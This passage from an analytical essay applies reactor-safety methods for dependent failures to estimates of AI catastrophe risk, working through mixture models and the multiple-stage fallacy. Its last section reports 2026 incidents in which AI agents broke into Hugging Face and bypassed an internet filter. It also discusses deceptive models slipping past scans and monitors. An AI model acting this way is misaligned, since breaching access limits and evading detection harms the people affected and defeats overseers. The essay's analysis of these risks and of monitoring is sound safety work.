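The rule covers only components that share a parameter. If the second valve came from another manufacturer, an analyst could give it its own rate and draw the two rates separately, even if one expert had guessed both from the same limited evidence. Carlsmith's method has the same weakness, because it draws randomly from a separate range for each premise.

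### Two arguments for one safety claim

Safety engineers often support a claim with two kinds of evidence, hoping that each will make up for the weaknesses of the other. For the software that protects the Sizewell B reactor in England, one kind of evidence concerned the quality of the design process and the other came from directly evaluating the finished system.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examined how much confidence a second argument adds. They distinguish uncertainty in the world, such as when a system will fail, from beliefs about the world, such as whether an argument's assumptions are true. Suppose each argument would justify 90 percent confidence if its assumption held, but there is a 10 percent chance that the assumption is false and the argument counts for nothing. One argument then justifies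 81 percent confidence. Someone who multiplied the two 19 percent doubts together would expect about 96 percent confidence from the pair.

If there is a 5 percent chance that both assumptions are false, Bloomfield and Littlewood get 85.5 percent confidence in the claim. If that chance is 1 percent, as it would be with independent assumptions, they get 89.1 percent. These figures are low partly because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously give no extra credit when both arguments are sound. If two sound arguments made the claim certain, the figures would be 94 and 97.2 percent. Either way, linking the assumptions lowers confidence by more than 3 percentage points.

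Assumptions are likely to be linked because a mistake in one suggests a wider misunderstanding. For example, if engineers discover that their tests did not resemble real use, they have reason to wonder whether they also wrote the wrong specification.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) gives a fuller model of one such case. Two arguments support the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The first is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure, which would justify 99 percent confidence in the claim if nothing were wrong with the testing. The second is verification, a mathematical check that the program matches its specification.

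The testers judge whether an output is correct by a standard called an oracle, and the verification relies on the specification. If the engineers have misunderstood what the system should do, the oracle and the specification may both be wrong. Littlewood and Wright make the worst-case assumption that every test passes if the oracle is wrong and every program passes verification if the specification is wrong.

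The table applies their formulas to an expert who is 80 percent confident in the specification and 80 percent confident in the oracle. It shows how much doubt about the claim remains after good results.

| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Verification alone | Tests alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent doubts) | 12% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 20% (always wrong together) | 12% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

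In the middle row, multiplying the two separate doubts gives 0.9 percent, about a seventh of the true figure. An engineer who already had the test results would gain very little from the verification.

In the last row, a successful verification makes the expert less confident. Initially, there is a 20 percent chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. A perfect test record raises that to 30 percent, because any program would pass with a faulty oracle. A successful verification raises it to 35 percent, because any program would also pass with a faulty specification. Verification also rules out many imperfect programs, but if the oracle is right, the tests have already ruled out nearly all of those bad enough to matter, so the main effect of verification is to make the specification more suspect.

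Littlewood and Wright found a much starker case by numerical search. After 10,006 tests without a failure, confidence in the claim is 99.96 percent. Adding a successful verification lowers it to 96.7 percent, even though the verification by itself would have raised confidence from 80 to 96.6 percent. They caution that some of the inputs look unrealistic, such as the expert's initial near certainty that the specification is right, and they leave open whether real experts ever hold such beliefs. They found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence.

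Their most encouraging example is weaker than it looks. Each argument alone leaves a doubt of 12 percent and the two together leave 4.5 percent, so adding the second removes almost two-thirds of the doubt. The two sources of doubt are negatively linked in the probabilities they list, although they describe the link as positive. The oracle is right 71 percent of the time when the specification is wrong and only 38 percent of the time when the specification is right. A negative link makes a second argument more useful. If the link were equally strong but positive, the same formulas would leave a doubt of about 9 percent.

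Suppose an AI model behaves perfectly in every safety test, and a scan of its internal activity finds no sign of deception. A safe model would produce both results, but so would a deceptive model whose developers had the wrong idea of what deception looks like. Adding the scan to the tests does little to rule out the second possibility.

Agreement between people can mislead in the same way. The correlation that banks inferred from tranche prices was a belief about defaults, but auditors accepted it as an observation. One modeller told MacKenzie and Spears in January 2007 that the formula "gives everyone a consensus", because everyone used the same model with roughly the same inputs. Ten banks reporting the same correlation therefore did not provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

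### A transition that happens once

If the world moves to AI systems more capable than people, it will probably do so only once, but researchers can still measure some of the dependence that matters. They have already measured how often programs written by different AI models fail on the same inputs. A company that runs thousands of AI agents could also log how often several of them break the same rule on the same day, and use those records to estimate a beta factor, as a nuclear plant does for its pumps.

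Copies of one model also resemble the identical valves because they share any flaw introduced in training, so testing one copy gives evidence about all the others.

We can't estimate the probability that alignment is hard from past frequencies, because there is no series of AI transitions, some with easy alignment and some with hard, to count. But several steps in an AI risk chain depend on how hard alignment is, including whether developers can build safe systems cheaply and whether they can correct unsafe ones after an accident. A forecaster who learned that alignment was hard should raise the probability of failure at each of those steps. The estimates are therefore linked, even if different companies take the steps in different years.

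Some links between the steps are causal and would exist whatever anyone believed. For example, AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage might have gained money and computers that would help them take control. An engineer can measure a causal link between two pumps by observing many such pairs. A forecaster studying a one-off transition can look at smaller incidents but has to judge how closely they resemble it, so the number they give for the link's strength is a belief.

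Counts from today's systems have the same limitation. If researchers found that ten of the best current models made 30 percent of their errors on the same tasks, that figure would apply directly only to those ten. It would be some evidence about their successors, and a forecaster would have to decide how much.

Asking more experts may not help much either. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of published estimates of physical constants, such as the speed of light. It found that physicists around the world were overconfident in their estimates, even though they checked one another's work. AI forecasters have far less to measure, and many have read the same few arguments.

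### What transfers without events to count

Reactor methods are harder to apply to a one-off event because a beta factor gets its meaning from a log of real failures. Without a log, the number an analyst picks for the link between two steps of an AI risk chain is not obviously better founded than the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate, which was the midpoint of two bounds a factor of a million apart.

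The conclusion is right about the numbers but too strong, because the rules of probability apply to beliefs as well as frequencies. The calculation for the two valves used only what the engineers already believed about the design, without any record of joint failures. The figure of 0.0026 was wrong because it contradicted those beliefs.

A betting argument shows what the contradiction would cost. Suppose an engineer accepts a probability of 0.0505 for each valve and 9.9 percent for the second valve once the first has failed, but insists on 0.0026 for both. Suppose also that she will trade bets at those prices. A bookmaker makes three trades with her:

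- He buys a ticket from her for $255 that pays him $100,000 if both valves fail.
- He sells her a bet for $9,900 that pays $100,000 if both valves fail, and refunds her money if the first valve works.
- He sells her a ticket for $500 that pays $9,900 if the first valve fails.

Whichever valves fail, he ends up $245 ahead. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The engineer can avoid it, without observing any valves, by raising her probability of a double failure to 0.005.

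Coherence of this kind is a weak test of an opinion. Another engineer who is 99 percent sure that the design is good would put the chance of both valves failing at about one in 10,000, a fiftieth of the first engineer's figure, and no bookmaker could exploit him either. Only evidence can show whose opinion was better, and for valves a hundred tests would largely settle it.

Nuclear regulators already accept some numbers that rest partly on belief. When experts disagree about which theory of earthquakes applies to a site, analysts may weight each theory by how strongly they believe it. The NRC notes that these weights are subjective and suggests recalculating the risk under different assumptions to see how much they matter. It also suggests a minimum of one in 100,000 for the combined probability of several human errors when analysts decide whether to drop an accident scenario. The minimum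 allows for links between the errors that nobody has modelled, such as an operator falling ill. Anyone who wants to use a lower figure has to analyse the dependence in detail.

These precedents apply only partly to AI. Earthquakes recur and operators make mistakes every year, so engineers have some experience to check their judgments against. The minimum of one in 100,000 comes from experience with control rooms, and there is no reason to expect the same figure to suit AI safeguards. AI developers could still adopt the practice of setting a minimum and requiring an argument from anyone who wants to go below it.

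For AI, evidence might arrive before the transition. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that alignment is hard, and says in advance that a certain training method will fail on the next generation of models with probability 80 percent if alignment is hard and 30 percent if it is easy. If the method fails, she is committed to raising the probability that alignment is hard to 73 percent, and to raising the probability of every step that depends on it. If she raised one of those steps' probabilities but not another's, a critic could ask her why.

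The final outcome would be a poor way to judge such forecasts. If one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent and another at 40 percent, and no catastrophe happens, the result favours the first by 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1. A single failure of the training method would favour "hard" over "easy" by 80 to 30, or about 2.7 to 1. Observers could therefore learn more about which forecaster to trust from a few intermediate results than from a safe transition, provided the forecasters had written down their expectations beforehand.

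## A shared-cause model of an AI catastrophe chain

Suppose a forecaster believes that AI agents will take control away from people if four things all go wrong:

1. Training gives the agents goals that their developers did not intend.
2. Companies release the agents without good evidence that they are safe.
3. Monitoring is too weak to catch an agent that tries to gain power.
4. Developers have no quick way to repair or withdraw agents already in use.

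Each of these could happen without the others, and she gives each a marginal probability of 0.4. If they are independent, all four happen with probability 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, or about 2.6 percent. The marginals alone allow a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 40 percent, so she has to decide how strongly the steps depend on one another.

### A beta factor for likely events

She could start with Fleming's model and a beta factor of 0.1. A tenth of each step's probability then comes from a cause that makes all four happen, so that cause has probability 0.04. The reactor formula adds the chance that all four happen for separate reasons:

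0.04 + 0.36⁴ = 0.057

This formula is an approximation for rare events. It adds 0.04 and 0.36 to get 0.4, which is right only if the shared cause and a step's own causes never occur together. But it then multiplies the 0.36s as if the separate causes could occur at any time, including when the shared cause already has. For a pump that fails one time in a hundred, the chance of both occurring together is about nine in a million, which is small enough to ignore.

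Here the steps' own causes matter only in the 96 percent of cases without the shared cause. To keep each step at 0.4, they must produce it in 37.5 percent of those cases:

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.375 = 0.4

P(all four) = 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.375⁴ = 0.059

The error is small in this example but grows with the probabilities. If each step had a probability of 0.95, the shortcut would put the probability of all four at 63 percent. The true figure must be at least 80 percent, because each step would fail to happen only 5 percent of the time. The corrected calculation gives 82 percent.

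The corrected model still fits AI poorly, because it requires a shared cause that makes every step certain. If alignment turned out to be hard, all four steps would become more likely, but companies might still hold back a dangerous product and monitoring might still work.

### Two kinds of world

A mixture model allows for a cause that only raises the probabilities. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 25 percent chance that alignment is hard. If it is, each step has probability 0.85. If it isn't, each has probability 0.25. Within either world the steps are independent. The marginals are still 0.4:

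0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4

P(all four) = 0.25 × 0.85⁴ + 0.75 × 0.25⁴ = 0.133

The 13.3 percent is about five times the figure that assumes independence, and 98 percent of it comes from the case where alignment is hard. In her model, the risk is 52 percent if alignment is hard and 0.4 percent if it isn't. The 13.3 percent is a weighted average of the two because she doesn't know which case is true, like the estimate for the two valves of unknown design.

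The steps are linked because each one that happens is evidence that alignment is hard. The first step has a prior probability of 0.4, of which 0.2125 comes from the case where alignment is hard. By Bayes' rule, if that step happens, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 25 percent to 0.2125/0.4, or 53 percent.

| Steps that have happened | Chance that alignment is hard | Chance of the next step |
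|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 40% |
| One | 53% | 57% |
| Two | 79% | 73% |
| Three | 93% | 81% |

The right-hand column lists the conditional probabilities for the chain rule, and their product is again 0.133. A forecaster who wrote 40 percent in all four rows would be assuming independence, even if she called every figure conditional.

### The same marginals, very different totals

The model assumes a 25 percent chance that alignment is hard, and gives each step a probability of 0.85 if it is and 0.25 if it isn't. The four marginals are equally consistent with the values in every row below, which also give each step an overall probability of 0.4.

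| Chance of the hard world | Each step, hard world | Each step, otherwise | All four happen | Fourth step, after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such world | not applicable | 0.4 | 2.6% | 40% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.5% | 46% |
| 25% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.6% | 62% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6.6% | 66% |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.25 | 13.3% | 81% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.1 | 20.9% | 85% |
| 40% | 1 | 0 | 40% | 100% |

Knowing the probability for each pair of steps would not determine the probability of all four either. In the 13.3 percent row, any two steps both happen with probability 0.2275. A beta-factor model with the same marginals and the same pairwise probability gives 16.4 percent for all four.

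To choose a row, the forecaster has to name a shared cause, say how likely it is, and explain how it raises the probability of each step. Carlsmith suggested some possible shared causes in his replies to Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a critique of his report. They included a fast take-off (a rapid jump in AI capabilities), civilisation's general incompetence at handling danger, and the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much more pessimistic writer on AI, is right about most things. Carlsmith doubted that the difficulty of alignment had much to do with when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds to it.

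His doubt matters because the joint probability falls from 13.3 to 6.6 percent if one of the four steps has probability 0.4 whether or not alignment is hard. The link between hard alignment and the release of unproven agents is the easiest to question. Hard alignment leaves companies without a safe product to sell instead, but it could also make the danger so obvious that they hold back. If the probability of release were 0.2 when alignment is hard and 0.467 otherwise, its overall probability would still be 0.4, but the joint probability would be only 3.6 percent.

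### Testing a chain of conditional probabilities

Carlsmith's six figures are already conditional, so correcting their product for dependence would count twice whatever dependence he had already allowed for. The mixture multiplied the independent figure by about five, and doing the same to his 5.1 percent would give 27 percent. The mixture can instead be used to test whether he raised his later figures enough.

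He gives 40 percent to step 3, that safe systems prove much harder to build, and also to step 5, that AI systems permanently disempower humanity. Suppose he thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the pessimists are right about AI, and that steps 3, 4 and 5 each have probability 0.85 if they are and 0.25 if they aren't. Step 3 then gets 40 percent, as in his report. But after steps 3 and 4 have happened, he should be 79 percent sure that the pessimists are right, and step 5 should get 73 percent. Changing only the figure for step 5 would raise his total to 9.3 percent.

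Carlsmith's 40 percent for step 5 could still be correct, because disempowering nearly everyone may be much harder than causing a trillion dollars of damage. If step 5 has probability 0.5 when the pessimists are right and 0.05 when they are wrong, a full update gives 41 percent. Readers therefore have to look at his reasons to judge whether he updated enough. He told Soares that he had been thinking of revising step 5 to reflect a stronger link between a trillion dollars of damage and humanity losing control.

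### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this kind of underestimate the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver judged the later stages by picturing Trump as he seemed at the time, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won the early contests. Trump won the nomination.

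The blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account of the fallacy. Much of it matches worries Carlsmith later had about his own estimate, such as updating too little on earlier steps. Yudkowsky also pointed out that some people multiply marginal probabilities where they need conditional ones, and that a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages.

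Soares quantified the last complaint. If a person tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the product of the probabilities tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between those figures, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from the method. When he tested himself, his quick figures for Carlsmith's three-step version were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. His figures for the six-step version were 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. He took the gap between the two results as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

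Soares proposes raising the later probabilities until adding further steps hardly lowers the total. He argues that if the world has already passed through one or two surprising stages that someone named in advance, some underlying force probably links all the stages. In the mixture model, the chance of the next step also rises, but only towards a limit of 0.85, so each added step still removes at least 15 percent of the total. Further steps would hardly lower the total only if the shared cause made the later steps almost certain.

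*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a related objection. Carlsmith asks in his steps whether people avoid a catastrophe, but the reviewer would ask whether they reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. A forecaster who considers only the next crisis may forget that people also have to get through all the later ones.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some outcomes do require many separate events, such as winning the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought the skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides and making any factor that links the steps a separate premise. The mixture model treats the difficulty of alignment this way. Carlsmith also thought three steps were close to the minimum for the AI argument, since advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem,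 and people have to fail to solve it.

jefftk had a personal reason to defend the method. Yudkowsky had called his estimate for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. jefftk pointed out that each of his probabilities assumed that everything before it had gone well. For instance, he thought it unlikely that running a simulation of a revived person would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He conceded that such updating is hard, and that in his first version the catch-all entries for "other" problems had added up to a 75 percent chance of failure.

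He also noted that website owners routinely break a sale into steps, estimate the share of visitors who complete each one, and multiply. The results are imperfect but much better than a single guess. This is good evidence that multiplying conditional probabilities works when people can measure them, as website owners can. AI forecasters can't measure theirs.

Nobody in this dispute denies the chain rule. A comment on the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* jokingly calls the belief that the rule is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", and attributes the real errors to poor conditioning and treating optional stages as required. Whether people who list steps tend to guess too low is a psychological question, and there is little evidence on it. Silver's forecast and Soares's eight-point gap are single cases. Soares's rule of thumb would make a three-step estimate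 eight times as high as a six-step one. Carlsmith got about 5 percent with both, but he had tried to keep his versions consistent.

The same bias can raise an estimate of doom if the listed conditions are for survival instead of catastrophe. Soares illustrated this with an argument that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone might assign these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three. If they had even a 40 percent chance when at least one was missing, the overall chance of survival would rise to about 54 percent.

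The dialogue then applies the criticism to a pessimist who says that two dozen things will change when AI becomes stronger than people, and that developers can't prepare for all of them on the first attempt. If developers handle each change independently with probability 0.95, the probability that they handle all 24 is 0.29. To raise that to 0.9, they would need a probability of about 0.996 for each change, which sounds absurdly confident. The optimist answers that the same kind of argument would have shown that nobody could build a program that draws pleasing pictures, since it must get hands, birds and colours right. Programs that learn to draw get all of these right because the skills share a cause.

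Lists of alternative routes to disaster raise the same difficulty, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. If ten routes each have a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening is 100 percent if no two can happen together, about 65 percent if they are independent, and 10 percent if they always happen together. Someone who lists routes to disaster therefore has as much reason to look for a shared cause as someone who lists steps.

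### When every barrier must fail

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, recasts the chain as four safeguards, all of which must fail for AI to destroy humanity over the next few thousand years. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research that would make it that powerful. If extremely powerful AI did arrive, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

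Their calculation uses conditional probabilities. They compare it to tossing four biased coins in turn and stopping at the first heads, where four tails mean destruction. For each of five imaginary people, the table gives the chance that each barrier holds once the earlier ones have failed.

| Person | Technical obstacles | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
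| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent and that the strong optimist is unreasonable. To keep the risk below 5 percent, someone who sees an 80 percent chance that either a ban or technical obstacles will prevent catastrophe needs more than 75 percent confidence that at least one of the other two barriers will hold. That argument is sound. The moderate optimist's 6.25 percent is weaker support, because it comes from giving each of four barriers a 50 percent chance, the 1 in 2ⁿ pattern that Soares criticizes. Adding a fifth barrier at 50 percent would lower the estimate to about 3 percent.

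The strong optimist's figures are conditional, so he must believe that the fourth barrier would still hold nine times in ten after the other three had failed. Suppose instead that 90 percent is the marginal reliability of each barrier, and that there is a 10 percent chance of a bad world in which each barrier has a 55 percent chance of failing, compared with 5 percent otherwise. The chance that all four fail is then 0.9 percent, about 90 times his figure of 0.01 percent. After three failures, the fourth barrier fails 55 percent of the time.

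Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four barriers as structurally independent, but competition between developers appears in their case against three of them. They argue that competition makes a ban hard to agree on, that laboratories with harmless but useless AI systems would keep working until they had ones they could exploit, and that researchers would keep building more powerful systems until oversight failed. If competition had prevented a ban, the remaining barriers would therefore probably have poor prospects too.

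### When an early failure helps

Dependence can also be negative. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might lead to a ban on dangerous research by convincing people of the danger and giving rival governments an obvious point on which to agree. They expect this to work only if AI clearly caused the accident and no small adjustment would have prevented it. They add that small accidents are likely but change little, while an accident large enough to bring about a ban is less likely and might kill the people who would have learned from it.

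If the first two steps of the four-step chain lead to a visible accident, and the public reaction halves the probability of each of the last two, the chain's total probability falls from 13.3 to 3.3 percent. That is close to the 2.6 percent for independent steps, so the public reaction nearly cancels the effect of the shared cause.

That result assumes people respond equally well in both worlds. If alignment is hard, the response may fail because developers have no real fix. A company that punishes a model for lying, for example, may only teach it to avoid lies that people detect. If the response works in the easy world and does nothing in the hard one, the total falls only to 13.1 percent, because nearly all the risk was in the hard world.

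Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how much people learn from disasters. Soares described the coronavirus as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and bet that governments would still not ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which changed policy after much smaller losses. He thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people would bring research bans and intense international coordination. Soares agreed that such a disaster might make a difference but thought it unlikely, because few AI systems would be strong enough to kill 50 million people and too weak to kill everyone.

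### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

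On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused most work that lets its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had also dropped a planned October release.

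These pauses are evidence for negative dependence. Two leading developers slowed down after visible failures that cost far less than a trillion dollars, and one of them gave up a product launch. A forecaster who had assumed that companies would ignore every warning short of a disaster should revise that assumption.

The pauses are weaker evidence that the later steps of a catastrophe have become less likely. The companies paused voluntarily and could resume, and the September incident happened about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Competitors kept going, and Google announced a new leading model on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026). The pauses also followed failures that people noticed, so they are little evidence of how companies would respond to an agent that hides its behaviour well.

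An incident and the pause that follows it can also move a forecast in opposite directions. The forecaster who gives a 25 percent chance that alignment is hard might expect an incident like these with probability 0.85 if it is hard and 0.25 if it is easy. The incident then raises her figure to 53 percent. If she also expects companies to respond with a serious pause 80 percent of the time if alignment is easy, because a fix is within reach, and 40 percent if it is hard, the pause lowers her figure to 36 percent, still higher than before the incident.

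These inputs are invented, but developers could replace some of the guesswork with counts. If OpenAI logged how often its agents broke out of their permitted environments per thousand hours of work, before and after each pause, outsiders could see whether the fixes had lowered the rate. The rate could also fall because agents had learned to avoid detection, so the company would also need to plant known violations in the records and check how many its monitors caught.
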